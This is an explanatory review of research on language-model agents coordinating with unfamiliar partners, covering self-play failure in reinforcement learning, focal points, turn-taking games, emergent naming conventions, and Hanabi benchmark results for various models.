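# Language-model agents coordinating with unfamiliar partners

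## What makes a partner unfamiliar, and why does self-play training fail with one?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, reads a written description of a situation and chooses an action or a message. Such agents now work alongside agents from other developers. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of coding software in which models from several providers write code together, and the older example of self-driving cars from competing firms sharing a road. These agents have the same goal, or nearly do, but they can still get in each other's way because nobody decided beforehand which of them does what.

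Researchers studied this problem before language models could act as agents, using programs that learn by reinforcement learning. Such a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. These programs often cooperate very well with the partners they trained with but badly with anyone else. Language models might do better, since their training text contains many examples of people hinting, bargaining and taking turns. To judge whether they do, we need to understand why the older systems fail.

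An unfamiliar partner is one that the agent has neither trained with nor agreed anything with beforehand, so the agent cannot know which conventions the partner follows. Trouble with such a partner usually starts with a convention, a rule of behaviour that works because all parties follow it, where a different rule would have worked as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) gives the example of driving on the right in the United States. Eating and sleeping, it notes, are not conventions, although everyone does them. Conventions need no explicit agreement. In David Hume's example, which the entry repeats, two men in a rowing boat must pull in time and manage it without a word.

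Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. It produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) explains why the method suits those games. When one player's gain is the other's loss, all optimal strategies are interchangeable, so a program's odd habits don't put it at a disadvantage. But in a cooperative game, two optimal strategies can be incompatible. In the paper's example, robots must swerve to avoid colliding. Each training run settles on left or right by chance, so robots from separate runs crash half the time.

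### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a simple game. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. If every lever is worth 1 point, strangers can do no better than pull at random, which matches one time in ten and averages 0.1 points. If one lever is worth 0.9 instead, the players can coordinate on it because it is the only one that differs from the rest.

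Self-play training misses this. Early in training, the two copies pull levers more or less at random. Some 1-point lever happens to produce a few more matches, the reward strengthens that choice, and soon both copies pull it every time. They collect 1 point per round, the most the game can pay, and have no reason to switch to a lever worth 0.9. A second developer who runs the same training also gets a perfect score, but chance determines which of the nine 1-point levers the agents settle on. When an agent from the first run meets an agent from the second, there is a one-in-nine chance that they learned the same lever, so they average about 0.11 points per round. Two agents that pulled the 0.9 lever would have scored roughly eight times as much. Across 30 training runs, Hu and colleagues found that agents scored perfectly in training but failed with strangers, as expected.

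Longer training would not help, because the agent already has the highest possible score on its training task. That task was to match a copy of itself, and nothing in it rewarded predicting what an outsider would do.

### Measuring the failure

Cross-play means testing an agent with independently made partners. Write J for the average score that a pair earns. Many games give the two players different roles (one moves first, say, or one gives hints that the other acts on), so a fair test of agents i and j tries them both ways round. Hayler and colleagues define the cross-play score as

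cross-play(i, j) = ½ × [ J(i in role 1, j in role 2) + J(j in role 1, i in role 2) ]

and researchers then average it over many pairs. The self-play score minus the cross-play score is the gap that the literature on coordination tries to close. In the lever game it is 1 − 0.11 = 0.89.

Self-play agents paired with unfamiliar partners can incur a loss, not just miss a reward. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, describe a game in which each of two players chooses A, B or C. The pair earns 2 if both choose A or both choose B, loses 2 if one chooses A and the other B, and earns 1 if either chooses C. Self-play agents settle on A or on B and earn 2 with their copies, but across a large population of them the cross-play average is 0. Choosing C would have guaranteed 1 whatever the partner did, unlike choosing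 the odd lever, which earns a reward only if the partner has reasoned the same way.

The same thing happens in larger games. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, Hu and colleagues' self-play agents scored 23.97 out of 25 points with their training partner but 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method.

Partners can be more or less unfamiliar. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, distinguish cross-play between agents from separate runs of one training method from cross-play between agents trained by different methods, which is usually the more demanding test of generality. They also trained 30 Hanabi agents, formed all 900 pairings, and estimated how often each new partner would have made the same move as the agent's training partner. That similarity correlated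 with the cross-play score at between 0.87 and 0.91, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. This is what one would expect if the agents had mostly learned one particular partner's habits, though a correlation does not establish the cause.

### Two versions of the problem

Zero-shot coordination is coordinating with an independently developed partner at the first meeting, with no prior agreement about the particular task. Hu and colleagues ask which learning method designers should all adopt if they must build agents separately for joint tasks that none of them can foresee. The designers can share a general method but cannot share what the training produces.

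Ad hoc teamwork is the older and broader problem. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) describes it as designing agents that can work with new teammates "without prior coordination". The founding paper, *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010), gives the example of strangers who run to help a badly hurt cyclist in a foreign park. They don't know who has a phone or knows first aid, and some share no language, yet they have to divide the work at once. For software, the paper proposes a substitution test, which replaces a random member of a team that can do the task with the candidate agent and records the score. The other members stay as they are, and may be old programs that nobody can change.

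Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination can require opposite behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues point out that, in the lever game, an agent built to join a population of self-play agents should pull a 1-point lever, because self-play agents never pull the odd one. An agent whose partner was also built to meet strangers should pull the odd lever. The right lever therefore depends on the kind of partner, and experiments on language models differ in which kind they use. Pairing a model with a program that imitates recorded human play is closer to ad hoc teamwork, while pairing models from two developers, each told to expect a stranger, is closer to zero-shot coordination.

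### Two remedies from reinforcement learning

Other-play, which Hu and colleagues introduced with the lever game, trains an agent to ignore arbitrary labels. The agent still plays with a copy of itself, but the interchangeable parts of the game are randomly renamed for each copy. If the agent settles on "lever 3", its copy's "lever 3" could be any of the nine 1-point levers, so the choice earns 1/9 on average. The odd lever isn't interchangeable with any other, so renaming doesn't affect it and choosing it earns 0.9. The agent therefore learns to choose it simply by maximising reward. In Hanabi, the interchangeable parts are the card colours. When 20 people from a board game club played with both a self-play agent and an other-play agent, the other-play agent won 15 of the 20 comparisons on identical decks and tied two. However, the developer must know the game's symmetries in advance, as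 Forkel and colleagues note, and Treutlein and colleagues proved that several incompatible solutions can survive the renaming. They propose a shared rule for breaking ties, but concede that this is the kind of arbitrary prior agreement that zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid.

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) presents a training method that prevents agents from developing private meanings for their actions. Suppose a Hanabi player tells a partner that a card is green. If the two have a convention of naming colours only for cards that are ready to play, the hint also means "play this", and a partner without that convention will misread it. At each step of training, the agent interprets all past actions as if a player acting at random had taken them, and plans as if everyone will act sensibly from now on. A random player's hint reveals only its literal content,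 so the agent learns no second meaning. It can still give useful hints because it expects its partner to act well on literal facts. Hu and colleagues proved that the method has a single solution for a given starting strategy, so separate training runs should arrive at the same behaviour. Developers can then repeat the procedure with that solution as the new starting strategy, which brings back inference about the partner's intentions one step at a time.

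The guarantee holds for games in which players take turns. When both players move once, simultaneously, off-belief learning is identical to self-play, so it does not help in the lever game. Hu and colleagues suggest ordering simultaneous moves artificially and hiding the first move from the second player. This fails in the lever game too, because the second player assumes the first pulled a lever at random. The second player therefore finds the nine 1-point levers equally good and the odd one slightly worse, and the pair again scores about 0.11. Hayler and colleagues add that off-belief learning would discard any convention that two partners formed while playing.

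Recent work also suggests that self-play need not fail. Forkel and colleagues used standard self-play but greatly increased the bonus for keeping choices random during training, then had the trained agent always take its most probable action. In Hanabi, this nearly closed the gap and beat earlier specialised methods when agents from separate training runs played together. The failure therefore comes from how developers have usually configured self-play, and a fair comparison with language models has to include the improved versions.

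### What changes with a language model

A language-model agent works from a text description of the game and usually gets no training on the task, whereas a reinforcement learning agent needs a very large number of practice games. The prompts, memory and code that turn the model into an agent are called a scaffold. In the scaffold from *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023), a memory holds the rules, a description of the current position and a list of past actions. The model reasons in words and picks one of the available actions, and a final component translates a phrase such as "reveal Bob's red cards" into a move in the game. The prompts are the same whether the agent plays with a copy of itself or an unfamiliar partner.

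Such an agent also has meaningful labels, which the lever game deliberately withholds. People who must match without communicating often look for a focal point, an option that stands out. Asked where to meet a friend lost in New York, they rely on shared knowledge of the city. Zero-shot coordination research in reinforcement learning has mostly excluded such cues to study the structure of the game alone. They are harder to exclude from a text description, because the levers need names and one of them has to be listed first. These cues give two language models another way to match, but the models can also fail to match if one chooses by the names and the other by the payoffs.

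The terms "self-play" and "unfamiliar partner" apply only loosely to language-model agents. For a language model, self-play normally means testing two instances of the same model together without first training them together, although Hayler and colleagues note that developers may tune models to work well with their own copies. Models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, so they are less independent than two reinforcement learning agents trained separately from scratch. A scaffold can also supply shared conventions, as in Agashe and colleagues' design, where the memory includes the game's conventions along with its rules. Two agents with the same memory are therefore not entirely unfamiliar to each other.

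One hypothesis is that knowledge from human text makes language-model agents more reliable with unfamiliar partners than reinforcement learning agents are. Agashe and colleagues stated an early version, reporting that their agents, unlike reinforcement learning methods, "exhibit robustness to unseen partners". In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) treat it as an open question whether skill at solving a task alone carries over to solving it with a partner. Hayler and colleagues found that leading models struggle to coordinate even in very small games.

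Results like these can appear to conflict because "reliable" can refer to how little the score drops with a new partner or how high the score with that partner is. An agent that pulls levers at random averages 0.099 with both its copy and a stranger, so its score doesn't drop, but it is useless. Trained agents can have a similar problem. In the Yokai environment, another cooperative test, Forkel and colleagues found that when a randomness bonus was large enough to make all training runs agree, they agreed on extremely poor play. The two measures can also rank agents in opposite orders. In the Hanabi tests of Hu and colleagues (2021), other-play agents dropped from 24.14 to 21.77 with partners from other runs, while first-level off-belief agents dropped only from 20.92 to 20.85 but still scored lower with those partners.

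The distinction matters particularly for language models because they may play a game only moderately well even with a familiar partner, which leaves their scores less room to fall when the partner changes. A small drop from a low starting score is therefore weak evidence that a model coordinates well with unfamiliar partners. A low score may also reflect poor play more than poor coordination, so Davidson and colleagues first measured how well each model did the task alone.

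## Do language models share conventions with people and with each other?

The hypothesis that language models cooperate well with strangers assumes that their training text taught them conventions that strangers also hold. But a model may know a convention without being disposed to follow it, or may know and follow it without correctly judging whether a particular partner does. For example, a traveller to Japan may know that people there bow in greeting but hold out a hand from habit, or may bow to a colleague who has lived abroad for years and expects a handshake. Asking a model to list the hint conventions of human Hanabi players tests only its knowledge, while pairing it with a partner tests its knowledge, disposition and judgment of the partner together, so further experiments are needed to find out why a pair failed.

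### Focal points

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two people who cannot communicate each choose a whole number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if their numbers match. Random choices would match once in a hundred attempts, but people often converge on 1, 50 or 100. Matching on these numbers wins the same prize as matching on 37 or 82, but they stand out because they lie at the ends or in the middle of the range. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points. Two players can both choose sensibly and still lose if 1 stands out most to one and 50 to the other.

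Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, draw on older experiments with people to distinguish several ways two players can arrive at the same answer. In primary salience, both happen to favour the same answer and choose it without thinking about each other. In secondary salience, each chooses what they expect the other to favour. In Schelling salience, they look for a uniquely suitable option, such as the Eiffel Tower as a meeting place in Paris. Because primary salience alone can produce matches, frequent matches between two models don't show that either one reasoned about the other.

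### Matching answers with people

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models 28 multiple-choice questions that economists had previously put to around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question has three versions. "Pick" asks for any option, "guess" asks what a partner would choose, and "coordinate" rewards both players only if they choose alike. The standard prompts for "guess" and "coordinate" described the partner as another language model. The researchers ran each question 90 times across three random orderings of the options. Their main analysis covers seven openly downloadable models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families.

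They measured the probability that two answers drawn from a group agree. If n_j of the n answers chose option j, this coordination index is

CI = Σ_j n_j(n_j − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

The normalised index is the probability that two randomly chosen people give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1 and, with five options, complete agreement scores 5. For example, if six of ten people choose Saturday and four choose Sunday, the probability of agreement is (30 + 12)/90, or 0.47, and the index with five options is 2.3.

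When the task was only to pick an answer, models agreed with each other much more than people did. In Nottingham, the Llama models scored 2.21 and the Qwen models 1.99, against 1.20 for people, whose personal tastes varied. But people gained far more from trying to coordinate. Their score rose to 2.18, while Llama's rose only to 2.50 and Qwen's to 2.14. This suggests that the models matched mostly because they already favoured the same answers.

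Aharon and colleagues conclude that the models did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse in Nottingham. Their scores for each model family make the Nottingham result less certain, because Llama scored higher than people there and Qwen only slightly lower. They also found that models from one family matched each other better than models from several families, because their answers varied less.

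On some questions, models and people differ in which answer they find salient. One question offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People who were trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. The models had the relevant knowledge but did not use it under the standard prompt, because when the prompt instead said that the model was in Nottingham with a human partner from the city, they chose Saturday night nearly every time and scored 4.74.

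Another question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida. The models tended to choose whichever option came first, which does not help when the two players see different orders, and the prompt about Nottingham did not change this. When prompted to choose the option most unlike the others, nearly all of them chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. Their score in the guessing version rose to 4.75, against 2.77 for people. They matched each other better than people did, but a model that chooses Ontario still fails to match a person who chooses Florida. Similarly, people often chose 2000 from a list that also included 1978 to 1981, whereas models frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

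More reasoning did not help. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B wrote longer justifications but often chose the first item of a shuffled list. With the Nottingham prompt, it often chose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the league. That year is relevant to the city but a poor guess at what most people would choose.

Aharon and colleagues also mixed human answers with answers from GPT-oss-120B. In the coordinate version, the mixed sample scored about 1.3 in both cities, 0.54 below people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 below in Nottingham. If the sample was evenly mixed, a quarter of the Nottingham pairs were two people, who score 2.18, and a quarter were two copies of the model, whose average cannot fall much below 1. To bring the overall average down to 1.3, the pairs of one person and one model must have matched at roughly the chance rate or worse. The standard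 prompt had told the model to expect another language model. When the prompt instead described a human partner from the same city, the loss shrank to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham. Much of the mismatch therefore came from what the model had been told about its partner, although a sizeable gap remained in Nottingham.

People and models did better together in the Bargaining Table game. Two players see disks of different values on a 9 × 9 board, and each independently assigns every disk to one of the two players. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. The researchers combined each model's choices with recorded choices by students. Pairs of a student and GPT-oss-120B earned about 61 points in total, compared with 51 for two people. Pairs with the smaller GPT-oss-20B earned about 47. The larger model behaved much like a simple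 cooperative rule that gives each disk to the nearer player. Players can probably coordinate more easily using distance on a board than using Florida's reputation.

A third task used 65 real searches for missing hikers. The model saw a terrain map and predicted where searchers had found the person. Prompts about how people move through terrain reduced the average error by 11 metres overall, but by 170 metres, from 2,580 to 2,410, when the hiker had ended up near a prominent feature such as a trail junction. The task tests whether a model can recognise places that attract people, but the hiker was not trying to match anyone's choice.

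### When similarity between models helps

Ballestero and colleagues gave players open-ended prompts, such as naming a letter or a city. They rewarded some players for giving the same answer as a partner, some for giving a different one, and some for any valid answer. Across 16 models, two copies of the same model matched 72% of the time when rewarded for matching, compared with 31% for two people. When rewarded for differing, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

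A short calculation shows why similarity helps players match but hurts them when they need to differ. If two players choose option j with probabilities p_j and q_j, they match with probability Σ_j p_j q_j. Suppose there are two options and each player chooses its favourite 90% of the time. Players with the same favourite match with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, while players with opposite favourites match 18% of the time. When the goal is to differ, players with the same favourite succeed 18% of the time, whereas tossing coins would succeed half the time. Ballestero and colleagues confirmed the trade-off by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, which made the models better at differing and worse at matching.

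In their written reasoning, the models often described the right strategy, including choosing an obscure answer when the task rewarded differing from the partner. Yet telling a model that its partner was an identical copy or a person changed its reasoning about the partner but, on average, hardly changed its results. A model that matches its own copy 72% of the time may therefore be making little use of what it infers about its partner.

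A model can match models from other makers only if it shares their favourite answers, and the evidence on whether it does is less settled. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and compared 50 responses from each. The responses formed a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined the data and found one dominant image followed by a long tail of distinct, rarer ones. It also found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas still passed the original study's similarity threshold. Much of the measured similarity therefore came from answering the same request, and the re-examination leaves open whether the wider effect is real.

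Coordination requires partners to make the same choice, not just use similar wording, so even a clearly dominant answer would have limited value. If two models each independently give that answer 60% of the time, both give it only 36% of the time. Models from different makers can also favor opposite choices. In an experiment by Hayler and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 called opposite signals "natural".

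The type of game matters even for copies of one model. In the one-shot games in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies that knew they shared an identity usually beat the game-theoretic baseline without communicating. For openly downloadable models, the result reversed in games that reward players for choosing different actions from each other and in the Battle of the Sexes, where players must match but prefer different options. Teams of more than two copies were also far less reliable.

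### Taking turns

In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple chooses between football and ballet. If both choose football, one partner gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If both choose ballet, the payoffs reverse. If they choose differently, both get nothing. People who play repeatedly often settle on taking turns, which would give each player 85 points over ten rounds.

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between two options. GPT-4 chose the option it preferred in every round, so it matched the program half the time and earned 50 points. Following the program's pattern would have earned it 85. The researchers reordered and renamed the options, changed points to dollars or coins, and retold the game as a cooking competition or a joint project, but GPT-4 still did not alternate.

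GPT-4 could nevertheless recognise the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move during play, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5, and when it observed the same game between two other players, it did so from round 3. Despite predicting its partner's moves correctly, it still chose its favourite. The researchers then asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting, and it began to alternate from round 5. This prompt led GPT-4 to use a prediction it could already make, whereas the Nottingham prompt had supplied information about the partner.

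Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The instructions said that the opponent might be a person or a program, but it was always GPT-4, in its basic form or with the prediction step. In the Battle of the Sexes, people matched the predicting version more often and scored higher with it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly but scores did not differ significantly. People were also more likely to believe that the predicting version was human. This is good evidence that the prediction step helps with human partners. But nobody in the trial played another person, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 coordinated as well as a human partner would have.

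Results for models newer than GPT-4 vary. In the repeated Battle of the Sexes games in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Two players can coordinate either by taking turns or by settling permanently on one option, so high coordination does not prove turn-taking. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) treats turn-taking as one of several stable outcomes of the repeated game, and suggests that predicting the partner's behavior before acting may be enough for models to settle on one of them.

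Alternation does not prove that agents are taking turns. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents changed their action after every round when they could not exchange messages. This happened across four games. One was Snowdrift, where taking turns means that one player cooperates while the other does not. Both agents alternated perfectly in 583 of 600 Qwen pairs, but in 88% of those pairs they made the same move at the same time, so they were not taking turns. In the Battle of the Sexes, the same mechanical habit would look like a successful convention.

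### How a population settles on a name

Models can also form a convention through repeated play. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used a naming game with 24 agents, all copies of one model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent saw a record of its last five interactions, and its prompt did not mention a wider population. The researchers shuffled the list for every choice so agents could not reliably match by picking the same position.

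Agents rarely matched at first, but then one letter spread until every agent used it. Three of the four models reached this point by about the fifteenth round of play across the population, and the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents and groups choosing from all 26 letters also reached agreement.

The populations settled on some letters more often than others. Sometimes individual preference explains this. When the list held the whole alphabet, agents strongly favoured A from the start and the population settled on A. But a collective bias also appeared when individual agents had no clear preference. Given only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, yet all 40 populations settled on M.

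The bias came from how agents responded to their history. They almost always kept their letter after a match and switched to their partner's after a mismatch. After two mismatches, however, they favoured M. An agent that had played M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, while an agent that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this compound, because each agent that favours M makes M a slightly better choice for every agent it meets. Testing only a single agent's first choice would not detect the bias.

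Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn an established letter by adding committed agents that always played the other one.

| Model | Populations settling on M (of 40) | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
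| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 populations that started out agreeing on Q switched to M without any committed agents, so the threshold there was zero. Earlier experiments with people had found that about 25% of the group had to be committed. Among the models, the threshold depended heavily on the model and the letter. An agent that joins such a group therefore cannot assume the existing convention will survive a few committed members.

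Critics argued that the results could not be distinguished from data leakage, meaning that the models had already seen such experiments in their training text. They also argued that an agent trivially reuses a word once the set-up has removed the alternatives from its memory. The team's *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this memory rule is standard in naming games and that the critics overlook the collective bias and the tipping points. The original experiments had also produced biased agreement with pairs of random six-character strings, which the models are unlikely to have seen before. For cooperation with strangers, where the behaviour comes from matters less than whether the partner shares it, since the hypothesis relies on knowledge from training text.

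The naming game is only limited evidence on that point. Agreement required repeated play with feedback after every choice, which strangers do not have at a first meeting. Ashery and colleagues also left for future work the study of populations that mix different models. The preferred letters differed between models, so two populations could each reach perfect agreement and their members could still choose different letters when they met, as happens with self-play agents from separate training runs.

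## How well do language models play Hanabi with new partners?

Agents in the naming game needed repeated feedback before they agreed on a letter. In the card game Hanabi, new partners have to interpret each other's signals from the first turn, and they can exchange dozens in a single game. Researchers used Hanabi to study coordination long before language models could play it, so it allows an unusually direct comparison between language models and reinforcement learning agents.

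### What a hint means in Hanabi

In Hanabi, two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, each running from 1 to 5. The 50-card deck has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5 in each colour. Players see everyone's cards except their own. Each player holds five cards in two- or three-player games and four in larger games.

On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint uses one of eight shared tokens and identifies every card of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. Discarding a card or playing a 5 recovers a token. A played card joins its stack if it is the next one needed. Otherwise it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives. The game ends when the team completes all five stacks or loses its third life. If the deck runs out first, each player gets one last turn. The team scores a point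 for each card on the stacks, up to 25, but losing all three lives normally reduces the score to zero.

Hanabi players have too few hint tokens to rely on literal hints alone. In a two-player game, the players draw 40 cards after the deal, one for each card they play or discard, and then take one last turn each, so they can play or discard at most 42 cards. A perfect score needs 25 plays, which leaves at most 17 discards. Each discard returns a token, as does playing each of the five 5s, so with the eight starting tokens the team can give at most 30 hints. Identifying 25 cards one at a time, by both colour and rank, would take 50 hints. A hint that marks several cards at once saves some tokens, but good players also play cards that they cannot fully identify. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100,000 two-player games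 between people and found that players knew, on average, only 0.88 of the two facts (colour and rank) about a card when they played it.

Those people used the H-Group conventions, a documented collection of strategies from the hanab.live community. Suppose the red stack stands at 1, so the team needs the red 2. Bob holds, from left to right, a red 2, a blue 4, a red 4, a yellow 3 and a green 3, and has received no hints. Alice hints red, which marks his first and third cards. Taken literally, the hint means only that these two cards are red. Apart from the card on the stack, there are nine red cards, and two of them are 2s. If Bob can see no other red cards, each marked card has a 2 in 9 chance of being playable, so he should not risk a life on either.

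The H-Group conventions give the hint a second meaning. Players normally discard their rightmost unhinted card, which for Bob is the green 3. If a hint does not include that card, it means "play the leftmost newly hinted card". Bob therefore plays his first card without knowing its rank, and the team scores. Alice has used one token instead of the two that a literal explanation would have taken.

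The position of the cards matters as much as their colour. If the red 4 were at the right end of Bob's hand, the same hint would refer to the red 4, because a hint that marks the card Bob would discard next refers to that card. Bob might then play it and lose a life, so Alice should hint "2" instead, which marks only the red 2. Even with the original hand, a partner who believed that hints refer to the rightmost marked card would play the red 4, and three such misunderstandings end the game.

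Both players need theory of mind, the ability to reason about what another agent knows, believes or intends. Alice has to predict how Bob will interpret the hint, and Bob has to work out why she chose it. They also have to remember what each of them has already learned, and a language model can fail at that even when the players agree on conventions.

### GPT-4-turbo with partners trained by reinforcement learning

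Agashe and colleagues tested four models that are now well out of date. Their scaffold listed what each player could deduce about their own cards. It also showed which card each stack needed next, because the models often miscounted. Before choosing a move, the model wrote down what its partner's last action probably meant. It then checked that the move it chose followed the rules and would not end the game.

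GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.33 points when paired with a copy of itself, while three reinforcement learning agents, each also paired with a copy of itself, averaged between 23.92 and 24.10. Among the other language models, GPT-4o averaged 8.33, GPT-3.5-turbo 1.33 and Mixtral 8x7B 0.33. GPT-4-turbo's score depended heavily on the scaffold. It averaged 10.33 without the step for interpreting the partner's action. With both that step and the check removed, it averaged 4.33 and lost all three lives in every game.

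The researchers then paired GPT-4-turbo with agents trained by off-belief learning, which prevents agents from developing private meanings for their actions. For comparison, they tested the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), an agent trained by self-play.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With a first-level off-belief agent | With a fourth-level off-belief agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.66 | 11.33 | 8.00 |
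| GPT-4-turbo | 13.66 | 15.00 | 12.00 |

SAD's score fell by more than half with each new partner, while GPT-4-turbo's hardly changed. GPT-4-turbo also scored higher in absolute terms, by about four points with each partner. This result supports the idea that a language model can cooperate with a new partner more reliably than a self-play agent can.

The evidence is weak, however, because each average comes from only three games. Agashe and colleagues report a margin of error of 2.94 points for the score of 15.00, which is larger than the apparent gain from changing partner. The comparison also uses a type of reinforcement learning agent known to fail with unfamiliar partners, whereas the scores of agents trained by other-play drop far less when their partner changes.

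The choice of partners probably helped too. Off-belief agents give hints whose literal content is useful, which suits a model that knows the rules but shares no private conventions with its partner. Fourth-level agents infer more from each other's actions, and GPT-4-turbo scored three points lower with them. This difference fits the explanation, but three games are too few to establish it.

An agent that scores 13.66 also has far fewer points to lose than one that scores 23.66. First-level off-belief agents, however, scored about 21 with each other in earlier tests, roughly six points more than with GPT-4-turbo. The partner may have raised GPT-4-turbo's score by playing its own turns well, which would have hidden a loss from poor coordination.

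It is also unclear which conventions, if any, the prompt included. Agashe and colleagues describe a memory that contains the game's conventions, but the Hanabi prompt in their appendix contains only the rules, the position and the available actions. If they supplied conventions, part of the result would reflect those instructions rather than the model's own knowledge.

GPT-4-turbo did better in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver onion soup in a small kitchen. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so hidden beliefs matter much less. Agashe and colleagues paired each agent with human proxies, which are programs trained on records of human play to stand in for human partners. Across five kitchens and both starting positions, GPT-4-turbo beat a reinforcement learning agent trained with such a proxy in nine of ten cases, although it played only once in each. The prompt described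 conventions that the two cooks had supposedly agreed on, although the proxies had not agreed to any. Much of the work in Overcooked is seeing what needs to be done next, so a model can be useful to an unfamiliar partner without the kind of inference that Hanabi requires.

### Stronger models and one mixed team

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five. In the main benchmark, every player on a team was a separate copy of the same model. Each model played ten games at each team size, and all models played with the same ten shuffled decks.

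The main benchmark used two kinds of prompt. The Watson prompt gave the position and what the hints had directly established about each card. The Sherlock prompt added deductions from the game software. After a red hint, for example, the software recorded that the unmarked cards were not red. The Sherlock prompt also included general strategy advice and an instruction to calculate probabilities before acting.

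A third setting, Mycroft, removed the software's deductions and made the model keep its own notes on what every player knew. Each turn, the model received its notes from the previous turn, updated them, rated the possible moves and chose one. This is closer to how people play, and it makes memory errors visible.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, generally scored above 13, while other models scored below 10. The best averages were about 15 to 18. In the Sherlock setting, Grok 3 Mini averaged 18.0 in three-player games and 17.4 in four-player games, and OpenAI's o3 scored slightly higher than Grok 3 Mini in two-player games. These scores are much better than GPT-4-turbo's but lower than good specialised agents' scores. R3D2, an agent trained to adapt to different team sizes, scores at least 20 with two to four players.

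Ramesh and colleagues also collected 80,699 scores from human games logged on the hobby website BoardGameGeek. The best models scored at roughly the 25th percentile of these games. People who log their games there are probably more experienced than average players, so the comparison does not show how the models would rank among the general public.

Many of the models' errors had little to do with conventions. One model played a green 5 when the green stack was at 2 and wrote that this would add three points, although the prompt included the rule that players must build the stacks in order. The extra information in the Sherlock prompt lowered the scores of nearly all the models without a reasoning stage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score, for instance, fell by 4.1 points.

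Keeping their own notes was difficult even for the strongest models. When they moved from Sherlock to Mycroft, o3 lost about 1.2 points, Grok 3 Mini about 2.1, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7 each. In a separate check of five-player games, another copy of o4-mini compared the notes with the software's record and rated their accuracy at 0.46 out of 1 for Grok 3 Mini and 0.25 for o4-mini. A player who has forgotten what a teammate knows will give poor hints, even if they both follow the same conventions.

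Ramesh and colleagues then tested mixed teams in the Mycroft setting, each with one Grok 3 Mini player and one to four o4-mini players. When each model played only with copies of itself, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams' average fell between those two scores. In five-player games, replacing one o4-mini player with Grok 3 Mini raised the score by about 1.7 points, although Grok 3 Mini took only a fifth of the turns.

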